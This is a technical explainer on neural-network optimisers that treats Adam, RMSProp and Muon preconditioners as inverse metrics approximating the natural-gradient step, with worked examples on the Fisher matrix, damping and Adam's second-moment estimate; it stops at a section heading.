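# Adam, RMSProp and Muon as approximations to a metric-weighted gradient step

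## In what sense is a preconditioner an inverse metric?

An optimiser trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on a set of examples. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, computes the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a small step downhill. People who train large networks mostly use more elaborate optimisers. RMSProp (2012) and Adam (2014) divide each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size. Muon (2024) takes the gradient of a whole weight matrix and evens out its strength across directions.

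An optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix called the preconditioner. Many researchers describe this matrix as the inverse of a metric, which is a rule for measuring how long a step is. *Riemannian Lyapunov Framework* (Wang, Patil and Dixon, 2026), for example, treats choosing a preconditioner as choosing a metric. The ideal case is the natural gradient, whose metric, the Fisher matrix, measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. The correspondence between preconditioner and metric is exact whenever the preconditioner is symmetric and positive definite. The proof takes two lines of calculus, but it doesn't determine which metric to use.

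### Terms

A network's weights come in matrices, roughly one per layer. A layer with weight matrix W takes an input vector x and returns Wx, so W has one row per output and one column per input. The loss L is a single number, which an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture defines as the average over the training examples of some measure of error. The gradient contains the partial derivative of L with respect to each weight, and can be written as a matrix G with the same shape as W or as a column vector g. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg at each step, where η is the learning rate. Averaging over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a noisy estimate of the gradient from a random sample, called a minibatch. In a modest run for *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) trained a language model of 162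 million weights for 10,000 steps with 1,024 text sequences in each minibatch.

Most optimisers also use momentum. They keep a matrix B, update it by B ← βB + G, and step along B instead of G. The contributions of successive gradients add up where the gradients agree and cancel where the gradient keeps flipping sign. Under a constant gradient, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the step grows towards η/(1−β) times that gradient, which is ten times the plain step at β = 0.9. Some implementations multiply G by (1−β), which makes B a moving average, an average over past steps in which older steps count exponentially less. RMSProp keeps a moving average of the squared gradient, v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g², which covers roughly the last hundred steps at β₂ = 0.99.

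Two facts about matrices come up throughout. Any matrix factors as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of unit length and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The diagonal entries of S are the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches the columns of V, and the largest is the spectral norm. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if dᵀMd > 0 for every nonzero vector d. Its singular values are then also its eigenvalues, the factors by which M stretches the directions it does not turn, and it has an inverse and a square root that are also symmetric and positive definite.

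### The metric-weighted step

Let d be a change in the weights. For small d the loss changes by about gᵀd. This linear approximation has no minimum, since the loss would go on falling for ever in the direction −g, so a sensible rule has to put a price on distance. A metric M supplies the price: it sets the length of d at √(dᵀMd). The step then minimises

gᵀd + (1/2η) dᵀMd.

The derivative with respect to d is g + (1/η)Md. Setting it to zero gives Md = −ηg, and therefore

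**d = −η M⁻¹g.**

Because M is positive definite, the expression curves upwards in every direction, so this is its only minimum. When M is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to plain gradient descent. For any other M, the preconditioner is P = M⁻¹. Conversely, given a symmetric positive definite P, setting M = P⁻¹ makes the optimiser's step the solution of the problem above.

In Chapter 3 of a set of course notes on neural network training, Grosse (2021) derives the two terms from a rule that chooses new weights to minimise the loss plus 1/η times their dissimilarity from the old ones, for any smooth measure of dissimilarity. Solving this exactly is about as hard as the original training problem. But if the dissimilarity term is weighted heavily, the weights barely move, so a linear approximation of the loss and a quadratic approximation of the dissimilarity are enough. M is the matrix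 in that quadratic approximation. A metric can therefore come from any smooth measure of difference between two networks, including how much their predictions differ.

The step resembles Newton's method, −H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. But M defines the length of a step, and nothing in the derivation requires it to approximate H, which describes the curvature of the loss. H also isn't always a valid metric, because the Hessian of a network's loss can have negative eigenvalues, which would give some steps a negative squared length. In practice, though, M and H can be close. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, interprets the Fisher matrix as an approximation of the Hessian.

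A variant of the metric-weighted gradient step fixes the step's length, as measured by M, and minimises gᵀd at that length. The step still points along −M⁻¹g, but its length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Optimisers that normalise their steps, such as Muon, are closer to this variant.

For any metric M, a step changes the loss by −η gᵀM⁻¹g to first order, which is negative unless the gradient is zero. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) uses this to show that any such rule lowers the loss if the steps are small enough. The network therefore still trains with a poor metric, though perhaps very slowly.

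Papers differ on which matrix they call the preconditioner. *Preconditioning for Accelerated Gradient Descent Optimization and Regularization* (2024) uses the term for the matrix that multiplies the gradient, and notes that some literature uses it for the inverse of that matrix. Cohen, Damian and colleagues use it for the inverse in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). Their preconditioner for RMSProp is diag(√v/η), which is a metric in the sense used here, with the learning rate included. Wang and colleagues give the inverse of diag(√v) as Adam's metric, whereas the derivation above gives diag(√v). In what follows, M is always the metric and P = M⁻¹ is always the matrix that multiplies the gradient.

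### Why "steepest" needs a measure of length

The negative gradient is the direction of steepest descent only if length means ordinary Euclidean length in the chosen coordinates, a condition textbooks often omit. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, illustrate this with a mountaineer who plans a route by drawing a line perpendicular to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, the same procedure gives a different route up the same mountain. Physical distance determines which map is right, but weight space has no such agreed distance.

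Plain gradient descent depends on the units chosen for the weights. Suppose we rewrite a weight b as b′ = 10b and adjust the rest of the network so that its outputs and loss stay the same. The partial derivative with respect to b′ is a tenth of the old one, and a change in b′ changes b by only a tenth as much. At the same learning rate, gradient descent therefore moves b a hundred times more slowly.

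A preconditioned step is also a plain gradient step in stretched coordinates. In the coordinates w′ = M^(1/2)w, the gradient is M^(−1/2)g, so plain descent moves w′ by −ηM^(−1/2)g. Multiplying by M^(−1/2) to return to w gives −ηM⁻¹g. *A universal preconditioner for simulating condensed phase materials* (2016) describes this equivalence for the relaxation of atomic structures, along with its practical advantage that the designer can look for a good notion of distance instead of trying to approximate the Hessian.

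If M never changes, the metric does nothing beyond this stretching. The researcher who blogs as leloykun calls that case Euclidean space "in disguise". RMSProp and Adam update their matrix during training, so no single change of coordinates covers a whole run, and the matrix can be read as a metric only one step at a time. Some ways of measuring length, including the spectral norm associated with Muon, can't be expressed by any fixed matrix M.

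### A loss with one steep direction

The two-weight loss L(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²) has its minimum at (0, 0). At the starting point (1, 1), the loss is 50.5 and the gradient (100a, b) is (100, 1). The gradient points almost entirely along a, although both weights are equally far from their optimal values.

A plain step multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, the first step lands on (0, 0.99) and cuts the loss to about 0.49, but b then shrinks by only one per cent per step and takes 459 steps to fall below 0.01. The learning rate can't be raised much further, because at η = 0.02 the weight a jumps between 1 and −1 for ever. At η = 0.021, a is multiplied by −1.1 at each step, so after fifty steps it has reached about 117 while b is still at 0.35. The *Momentum* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning has a similar case in which, after twenty steps, one weight is at −0.39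 and approaching its target while the other has reached −1,673.

Under the metric M = diag(100, 1), a move along a is ten times as long as an equal move along b. Multiplying the gradient (100, 1) by M⁻¹ gives (1, 1), and a single step with η = 1 reaches the minimum.

The M in this example is exactly the Hessian of the loss, but a metric does not have to be perfect to help. With diag(50, 1), which is off by a factor of two in the steep direction, a learning rate of 2/3 cuts both errors to a third of their size at every step, and five steps bring them below 0.01. A bad metric can make convergence worse. With diag(1, 100), which swaps the two directions, the ratio between the rates of the fastest and slowest directions grows from 100 to 10,000.

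### The limit on the learning rate

The threshold of 2/100 in the example is an instance of a general rule. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ in some direction, the gradient at distance x from the minimum is λx, so each step takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, that is, if

**η < 2/λ.**

When the learning rate is above the limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With many weights, the eigenvectors of H split the problem into independent directions, each with its own multiplier 1 − ηλ, and the largest eigenvalue sets the limit for all of them. According to the draft notes *Modern Optimizers*, a good metric is useful in practice because the most sensitive parameter usually caps the learning rate for the whole network.

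How much this slows descent depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. According to Distill's *Why Momentum Really Works*, the best single learning rate for plain descent is 2 divided by the sum of those two eigenvalues, and it multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. In the example κ is 100, so the factor is 99/101 and getting the error below 0.01 takes 231 steps. Optimally tuned momentum replaces κ by its square root, which lowers the factor to 9/11 in the long run. It also raises the limit on the learning rate to (2 + 2β)/λ. This large gain requires no change of metric, so momentum and preconditioning are separate remedies for slow convergence, and most modern optimisers use both.

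With a metric M, each step takes the error from x to (I − ηM⁻¹H)x, so the stability condition becomes η < 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹H. When M = H = diag(100, 1), both eigenvalues equal 1, so any positive η below 2 works and neither direction limits the step size for the other. This condition holds only locally for a network, because the loss is quadratic only in a small neighbourhood and its curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless find that it describes much of RMSProp's behaviour.

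### The metrics to come

For the 162-million-weight model that Frans and colleagues trained, a full metric would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, or about 100 petabytes at four bytes each. Nobody stores or inverts a matrix that large. The optimisers that follow differ in what they put in M and how much of it they keep.

Some metrics depend on the gradient they multiply. The simplest form of the metric in *The Optimiser Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) is M = I + ggᵀ. It gives the step −ηg/(1 + ‖g‖²), which amounts to a smooth version of gradient clipping, the practice of capping the length of very large gradients. Muon's step can also be written with a metric that depends on what it multiplies, provided its momentum matrix B has linearly independent rows.

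| Metric | Step | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, M = I | −ηg | Plain gradient descent |
| Fisher, M = F | −ηF⁻¹g | Natural gradient |
| Diagonal, M = diag(√v) | −ηg/√v, entry by entry | RMSProp; Adam, with momentum in place of g |
| Kronecker-factored, two small matrices X (outputs) and Y (inputs) per layer | −ηX⁻¹GY⁻¹ | K-FAC, Shampoo |
| Gradient-dependent, for example (BBᵀ)^(1/2) applied on the output side | −η(BBᵀ)^(−1/2)B | Muon |

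## What is the natural gradient, and why is it not computed exactly?

Every metric gives a step that lowers the loss if the step is small enough, so a designer needs some other reason to prefer one metric. Shun-ichi Amari offered one in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996). He reasoned that weights matter only through the predictions they produce, so the length of a step should be the amount by which it changes those predictions. This leads to the Fisher matrix F and the natural gradient, F⁻¹g. His better-known paper, *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), suggests that the method might also shorten plateaus, the long stretches of training in which the loss barely falls.

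### From predictions to a matrix

A language model assigns a probability p(y|x) to each possible next word y after a text x. A network trained on squared error also defines a probability distribution if its output is taken as the mean of a normal distribution. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over outcomes y drawn from p. It is zero only when p and q are identical.

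Let p be the predictions at the current weights and q the predictions after a small step d. Write s for the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights, and K for its matrix of second derivatives. A Taylor expansion gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + sᵀd + ½ dᵀKd + smaller terms.

Now average over y drawn from p. The average of s is the sum over y of the gradients of p(y), which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so the linear term vanishes. For the quadratic term, K equals ∇²p/p − ssᵀ, and the average of ∇²p/p vanishes for the same reason. That leaves

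**KL = ½ dᵀFd + smaller terms, where F = E[ssᵀ].**

The average E is over inputs x from the data and labels y sampled from the model's predictions. Using the training labels instead gives the empirical Fisher, a different matrix. Swapping p and q changes only the smaller terms.

*The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2012) gives a two-parameter example, a pair of normal distributions with unit variance and means 3θ₁ + θ₂/3 and θ₁/3. Its Fisher matrix F has 9.11 and 0.11 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The diagonal entries show that the predictions respond far more strongly to θ₁ than to θ₂, and the off-diagonal entry shows that the two parameters push the predictions in much the same direction. Suppose training starts at (1, −1) and the optimum is (0, 0). The gradient is (8.11, 0.89), so plain gradient descent lowers θ₂ when it should raise it. The condition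 number of F is about 6,900, and even at the best single learning rate plain descent needs roughly 16,000 steps to cut the error a hundredfold. The natural gradient with η = 1 reaches the optimum in one step, because in this model F is also the Hessian.

### Invariance to reparametrisation

The KL divergence depends on the model's predictions, not on how the model is parameterized, so a natural gradient step also does not depend on the parameterization, provided the step is very small.

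Suppose a coin has probability p of heads in the model, and half of the recorded tosses came up heads. The loss is −½ log p − ½ log(1−p). Its slope is (p − ½)/(p(1−p)) and F is 1/(p(1−p)), so the natural gradient is p − ½. Most classifiers would instead use the logit, z = log(p/(1−p)), as the parameter. The slope with respect to z is p − ½ and F is p(1−p), so the natural gradient is (p − ½)/(p(1−p)). A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so the step in z moves the probability by −η(p − ½), the same as the step in p. The plain gradient descent step depends on the choice of parameter. At p = 0.1 and the same small learning rate, it moves the probability about 123 times as far when the parameter is p as when it is z.

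*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives the general proof, which uses the chain rule. If the weights w are a smooth, invertible function of new weights u, and T is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂w/∂u, then in the new coordinates g becomes Tᵀg and F becomes TᵀFT. The natural gradient there is (TᵀFT)⁻¹Tᵀg = T⁻¹F⁻¹g, and moving along it changes w by T times that, which is F⁻¹g.

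The proof treats the relation between u and w as linear over the length of the step, and for a finite step it usually isn't. This is where one natural gradient step takes the coin, starting from p = 0.1:

| η | Probability after a step in p | Probability after a step in z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1040 | 0.1041 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.904 |

At η = 1, the step in p reaches the best value exactly, while the step in z overshoots it badly. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the disagreement about a hundredfold per step, but covering the same distance takes ten times as many steps, so the disagreement over a whole path shrinks only about tenfold. It disappears only as η approaches zero. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) describes the usual update as Euler's method applied to a differential equation that is invariant to the choice of parameters.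 Each update moves in a straight line along the tangent to the solution curve, and the optimiser then recomputes the direction. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that more accurate solvers reduce the error but don't remove it.

Affine changes of coordinates, which only stretch, rotate, shear or shift the weights, are an exception. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that a finite step is exactly invariant under them. The change of units b′ = 10b, which slowed plain descent a hundredfold, is affine, so it does not affect a natural gradient step at any η.

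Amari calls F "the only invariant metric" in a stronger sense than independence from the choice of weights. Martens shows that a whole family of matrices transforms correctly under a change of weights, including the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher, though not the Hessian. F is unique, up to a constant factor, only if distances must also stay the same when the outcomes are recorded in a different but equally informative way. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) credits this uniqueness result to Čencov.

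### The natural gradient as a second-order method

Invariance to parameterization doesn't make a method fast. Amari's argument for speed was that learning from a stream of examples with the natural gradient is eventually as accurate as the best method that can revisit all of them. Martens points out that plain stochastic gradient descent achieves the same long-run rate if its weights are averaged over time. A good matrix helps training escape a bad starting point faster, and the geometric picture doesn't explain that.

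Martens explains the natural gradient's speed in terms of curvature. A second-order method approximates the loss near the current weights by a quadratic, gᵀd + ½dᵀCd for some curvature matrix C, and steps to its minimum. Newton's method uses the Hessian H as C, the natural gradient step with η = 1 uses F, and plain descent uses a multiple of the identity large enough that the step doesn't overshoot in the direction of highest curvature. On this view, the natural gradient is faster to the extent that F approximates the curvature of the loss well.

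To see how good, let z be the network's outputs for one example and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. Let ℓ be the loss on that example and Λ its matrix of second derivatives with respect to z. The Hessian is the average over examples of

JᵀΛJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is the average of the first term alone, and it equals the exact Hessian of the loss after replacing the network with its linear approximation in the weights. It therefore keeps the curvature of the loss function and drops the curvature of the network, which enters the Hessian multiplied by the output errors ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ. The dropped term is zero if the network fits every example perfectly, or if, for each input, the errors average to zero over the labels that occur with it.

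The Fisher matrix has the same form, the average of JᵀΦJ, where Φ is the Fisher matrix of the predicted distribution with respect to z. For a softmax output, which turns z into a vector of probabilities p, both Λ and Φ equal diag(p) − ppᵀ. For squared error, both are the identity. Λ and Φ are equal when the loss is a negative log-likelihood whose second derivatives with respect to z don't depend on the label.

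The equality between F and the Gauss-Newton matrix can fail in ordinary models. Martens gives the example of a network that predicts both the mean and the logarithm of the variance of a normal distribution. If both outputs are 0 and the label is 2, Λ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). This matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so no Gauss-Newton metric exists. Φ at the same point is diag(1, ½), so F is still usable. Even for softmax, the equality holds only if the softmax is treated as part of the loss. Treating it as the network's last layer instead changes the Gauss-Newton matrix but not F.

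Experiments between 2002 and 2012 found that the Gauss-Newton matrix worked much better than the Hessian for training networks, even though it leaves out part of the Hessian. Martens tentatively suggests that the omitted term is unreliable over any distance, since its sign depends on whether each output is currently too high or too low, and that can change from one step to the next. The term can also create negative curvature, along which the loss falls without limit in the quadratic model. But Martens's own convergence results, which assume a quadratic loss, favour the Hessian, and Martens leaves the discrepancy as an open question.

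### Damping

The derivation of the metric-weighted step required M to be positive definite, but F is often only positive semidefinite, meaning that dᵀFd is never negative but can be zero for a nonzero d. Each example raises the rank of F by at most the number of network outputs. With one output, 1,000 examples and a million weights, at least 999,000 independent directions have zero length under F, so F has no inverse. To first order, a step along any of these directions changes none of the predictions F is computed from. Even when F is invertible, its smallest eigenvalues produce steps far too large for the quadratic approximation to be accurate.

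The standard remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity, so that the step becomes

**d = −η (F + εI)⁻¹g.**

Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, damping multiplies the gradient by 1/(λ + ε) instead of 1/λ. With ε = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 1 gives a factor of 0.99 instead of 1, an eigenvalue of 0.01 gives 50 instead of 100, and an eigenvalue of one in a million gives about 100 instead of a million. Damping barely changes the step in steep directions and turns it into plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of η/ε, in flat ones. A smaller η would also shrink the large steps, but it would shrink the good parts of the update by the same factor. Martens reports that damped updates made much more progress on the networks of around 2010 than undamped ones, even after rescaling the undamped ones optimally.

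F + εI is a valid metric that penalises changes in the predictions and also, less heavily, changes in the weights themselves. But the identity matrix doesn't transform the way F does, so a damped step depends on the parametrisation even when it is infinitesimally small. In practice, the invariance that motivated the natural gradient is only approximate, because steps are finite and because everyone who uses the method on a large network damps it.

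### What the exact method costs

On very small problems, F can be built and inverted directly. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (Paka-Hegde, 2026) does this for three regression problems and a network of 692 weights. On linear regression with ten well-scaled inputs, the exact method converged in 18 steps and Adam in about 600. On a badly scaled version, the exact method took 44 steps and Adam about 1,000. On the network, the exact method oscillated and hadn't converged after 500 steps, and Adam reached a lower loss. The learning rates were chosen for stability rather than speed, so the step counts are only rough, but the contrast between regression and the network fits Martens's account, in which the method excels where the quadratic model is accurate and a network's loss fits that model less well.

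The Fisher matrix of that network has 478,864 entries, which take up about two megabytes. For a model with 100 million weights, small by the standards of 2026, F has 10¹⁶ entries and takes up 40 petabytes, or half that if we use its symmetry. The number of operations needed to invert F grows with the cube of the number of weights and is around 10²⁴ here. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about twelve days. Because F depends on the model's current predictions, the inverse would have to be recomputed at every step, and a run of 10,000 steps would take over 300 years.

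The natural gradient step can be computed without forming F, however, because it only requires solving the linear equations Fx = g for x. The conjugate gradient method does this by repeatedly multiplying vectors by F. Because F has the form JᵀΦJ, each product takes only one forward pass through the linearised network, a small multiplication per example, and one backward pass. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as the practical route for the natural policy gradient, the version of the method for models that choose actions. Each product takes about as much computation as one or two gradients, so a solver that needs fifty products makes a single step as slow as fifty to a hundred ordinary ones. The solver also needs more iterations when the eigenvalues of F are widely spread, which is when the natural gradient is most useful. Researchers have trained small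 transformers with the full Gauss-Newton matrix without forming it explicitly, but as an experiment rather than a practical training method.

Another approach estimates F from a small sample of N examples. A matrix identity then replaces the system of one equation per weight with a system of one equation per example. *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks* (2025) uses this to reduce the number of operations to N³ plus N² times the number of weights. For 100 million weights and 1,000 examples, that is about 10¹⁴ operations, ten billion times fewer than direct inversion. The method still needs one gradient per example, and storing them all at once takes 400 gigabytes. With one output per example, the estimated F is also zero in all but 1,000 of the 100 million directions. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (2026) instead keeps the same F for several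 steps, which often cuts training time by orders of magnitude compared with inverting F at every step, but the metric then lags behind the weights.

Commonly used optimisers approximate F much more coarsely than this. A diagonal metric for the same model needs only 10⁸ numbers, or 400 megabytes, and a pair of Kronecker factors for each layer usually needs a few times that. Both methods keep a moving average of statistics that take little compute to collect, instead of computing F afresh at every step.

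## What do RMSProp and Adam approximate?

RMSProp and Adam keep an average of squared gradients, v, for each weight. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix F is also an average of squared gradients, and *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) describes v as an approximation to that diagonal. Getting from F to v takes several substitutions, though, and researchers still argue about the one that replaces the model's predictions with the training labels.

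### The algorithms

Both methods descend from AdaGrad. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, designed it for data in which most features are absent from any one example but the rare ones are informative, such as unusual words in a document. AdaGrad keeps a running sum u of squared gradients and updates the weights w, entry by entry, with

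1. u ← u + g²
2. w ← w − ηg/√u

A weight attached to a rare word receives few gradients, so its u stays small and its steps are large when the word appears. Duchi and colleagues also gave a version that sums the full matrices ggᵀ, but it is impractical for models with many weights. They likened their algorithms to second-order descent, except that AdaGrad takes roots of the matrices. Because u never shrinks, AdaGrad's steps get shorter throughout training.

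RMSProp replaces the sum with a moving average:

1. v ← 0.9v + 0.1g²
2. w ← w − ηg/√v

Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky presented RMSProp in their 2012 lecture slides, *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, and credited it to unpublished work by Tijmen Tieleman. It was meant to fix an older method, rprop, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and fails on minibatches. Suppose a weight's gradient is +0.1 on nine minibatches and −0.9 on the tenth. The gradients add up to zero, so the weight should end up roughly where it started, but rprop takes nine steps one way and only one step of about the same length back. RMSProp instead divides the gradient by √v, which changes slowly between minibatches. If √v stays near 0.3, the root mean square of those ten gradients, RMSProp takes nine steps of 0.33η one way and one step of 3η back, which cancel.

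Adam adds momentum and corrects for starting its averages at zero. At step t, with b for the momentum written as a vector, it computes

1. b ← β₁b + (1−β₁)g
2. v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g²
3. b̂ = b/(1−β₁ᵗ)
4. v̂ = v/(1−β₂ᵗ)
5. w ← w − ηb̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The corrections in line 4 matter most early on. After one step v is only 0.001g², so an RMSProp step with the same β₂ and no correction would be about 32 times too long. With both corrections, Adam's first step moves every weight by almost exactly η. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant doesn't change the steps, because b̂ and √v̂ are scaled by the same factor.

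Kingma and Ba connected Adam to the Fisher matrix in one sentence of their related-work section, without deriving the connection. They called Adam "more conservative" than the natural gradient because it divides by the square root of its estimate of the Fisher diagonal.

### Training labels in place of the model's

The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the training data, whereas F uses labels sampled from the model's predictions. Martens points out that the empirical Fisher takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes the gradients it needs. Sampling a label from the model for each example requires an extra backward pass.

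The price is that the metric now depends on how large the model's errors happen to be. Take a regression with one weight w, one label y and the loss ½(w − y)², and let the residual r = w − y be 0.1. The gradient is 0.1. The squared-error loss corresponds to a normal distribution with variance 1, so F = 1. At η = 1 the natural step is therefore 0.1, which lands exactly on y. The empirical Fisher is r² = 0.01, and dividing by it gives a step of 10, a hundred times too long. Dividing by its square root, as Adam does, gives a step of 1. The same calculation for other residuals gives:

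| Residual | Natural step | Empirical-Fisher step | Square-root step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

The empirical-Fisher step grows as the weight approaches the optimum, while the square-root step has constant length and so needs a decreasing learning rate to converge.

All the steps agree when the residual is 1, which is the typical error under the model's assumption of unit variance. With many examples, the empirical Fisher is the average of r². If the labels scatter around their mean with standard deviation 1 and w is off by 0.1, that average is 1.01, so the empirical Fisher is almost exactly right. The approximation is good when the model's errors are about as large as its predictions imply, and poor when they are much larger or smaller.

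### The diagonal in place of the full matrix

Keeping only the diagonal discards all information about how the weights' effects overlap. In Sohl-Dickstein's two-parameter example, dividing the gradient (8.11, 0.89) by the diagonal of F gives (0.89, 8.0). This still moves θ₂ the wrong way, and most of the step is now in θ₂. The condition number falls from about 6,900 to about 330, but the full F would reduce it to 1.

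*Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) constructs a regression with 2d weights. The inputs to the first d weights are perfectly correlated, and the rest are independent. The largest curvature is d in the first half of the problem and 1 in the second, but every diagonal entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is 1, so dividing the gradient by the diagonal leaves it unchanged.

Hwang (2024, *FAdam*) justifies keeping only the diagonal of F by citing a 2019 result by Amari and colleagues that, in random deep networks, the off-diagonal entries are smaller than the diagonal ones by a factor that grows with the square root of the matrix's size. But there are many more off-diagonal entries, so their combined effect can still be large. For example, a matrix with 10,000 rows, 1 on the diagonal and 0.01 everywhere else has one eigenvalue of about 101, and all its others are 0.99.

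### The square of the average in place of the average of the squares

The diagonal of the empirical Fisher averages the squared gradients of individual examples. Adam averages the gradients over the minibatch first and squares the result. For one weight, let μ be the mean gradient, σ the standard deviation between examples and n the batch size. The expected values are

**μ² + σ² for the average of squares, and μ² + σ²/n for the square of the average.**

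Averaging removes most of the noise before Adam squares anything. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the numbers are:

| Batch size | Expected squared gradient | Share due to the mean | Mean gradient divided by the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 9% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 91% | 0.95 |

These are also the gradients of the one-weight regression with scattered labels, where F = 1. At batch size 1,000, v is about 90 times smaller than F, whereas at batch size 1 it is close to F. At the larger batch size, v is mostly the square of the current mean gradient, which measures neither curvature nor noise.

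The batch size therefore changes Adam's metric as well as its noise, which explains the common rule of scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. A batch n times larger means n times fewer steps over the same data, so plain descent needs an n times larger learning rate to cover the same distance. Under Adam, when noise dominates, √v shrinks by a factor of √n and lengthens the steps by that factor, so the learning rate only has to grow by the remaining √n. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses the formula to reconstruct v for the Pythia language models, whose intermediate checkpoints omit it. With 256 text sequences, the estimated error in the resulting update is about 4% if the noise is normally distributed.

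If Adam works because it approximates the natural gradient, averaging squared per-example gradients should help. Kunze, Townsend and Barber (2021), in *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a small image-classification benchmark, and got 55.6% accuracy, against 68.0% for Adam. The comparison is weak because the larger v made the steps much shorter and they didn't retune the learning rate. Accuracy rose to 69.0% when they converted the per-example squares back into an estimate of the minibatch quantity, but that version estimates the same v as Adam and is no closer to the Fisher matrix. *Batch size invariant Adam* (2024) proposes a compromise, averaging the squared gradients of small groups of fixed size within each batch, so that v no longer depends on the batch size.

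*Per-example Gradients* (Roulet and Agarwala, 2025) reports a better test on a language model with 151 million weights, using a batch size of 64 and a learning rate tuned for each method. The per-example version trained less stably than Adam. Clipping large gradients removed the instability, but the final loss was still worse than Adam's, 3.10 against 3.06. A version that kept only the variance σ² did worse still. A version that kept only μ², with clipping and with negative estimates discarded, reached 3.05, slightly better than Adam, but took 20% more time. The paper also measured the two parts of Adam's v during training. Averaged over all the weights, the μ² part was larger than the σ²/n part at the start, and the two were comparable until the end. So v was not proportional to the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, and moving it closer to that diagonal made training worse.

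Liu and colleagues suggest why μ² might be useful. In their regression with correlated inputs and full-batch gradients, dividing by the size of the gradient makes the effective learning rate rise as the gradient shrinks, until it reaches the stability limit. Each part of the problem has its own limit, which the diagonal of the curvature matrix couldn't supply. With gradients from single examples, noise dominates and the effect disappears. Adam then behaves like division by the square root of the Gauss-Newton diagonal, up to a factor that depends on the loss. Their proofs cover only linear regression, but Roulet and Agarwala's language-model results are consistent with them.

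### Past gradients, epsilon and momentum

F describes the model at its current weights, whereas Adam's v averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps when β₂ = 0.999. A squared gradient takes about 700 steps to lose half its influence. The averaging is necessary because a single minibatch gives a very noisy estimate, which may be zero for some weights. But Hwang notes that the averaging adds up metrics from different points in weight space as if the space were flat, which has no geometric justification.

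It also makes Adam slow to recover from unusually large gradients. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually about 0.1, so that v is 0.01, and one minibatch produces a gradient of 10. Then v jumps to 0.11 and the steps shrink to less than a third of their usual length. About 2,300 steps later, v is still twice its normal value. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) proves that rare large gradients can slow progress this way even when the noise has finite variance, because each new one arrives before v has recovered from the last.

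The constant ε resembles the damping term that natural gradient methods add to F, but Adam adds it after taking the square root, so the metric is diag(√v̂ + ε). At 10⁻⁸, ε mainly prevents division by zero, and for a weight whose √v̂ is 10⁻³ it changes the step by one part in 100,000. If ε is much larger than √v̂, Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum and the same learning rate, η/ε, for every weight.

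With momentum, the preconditioner multiplies b, a running average of the gradients, instead of the current gradient g. At β₁ = 0.9, b averages over about ten steps, which cuts the variance of the noise to about a nineteenth if successive minibatches are independent and the weights barely move. But Adam loses the guarantee that a small enough step lowers the loss. A step along −M⁻¹b raises the loss to first order whenever gᵀM⁻¹b is negative, which can happen just after the gradient changes direction. Adam averages the gradients and then applies M⁻¹, whereas RMSProp with momentum usually applies M⁻¹ first. Hwang prefers applying it first because each gradient is then scaled using the metric from its own step.

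After all this, a natural gradient method would still divide by v. Adam divides by √v, a choice with several competing explanations.

### Is the empirical Fisher a Fisher matrix?

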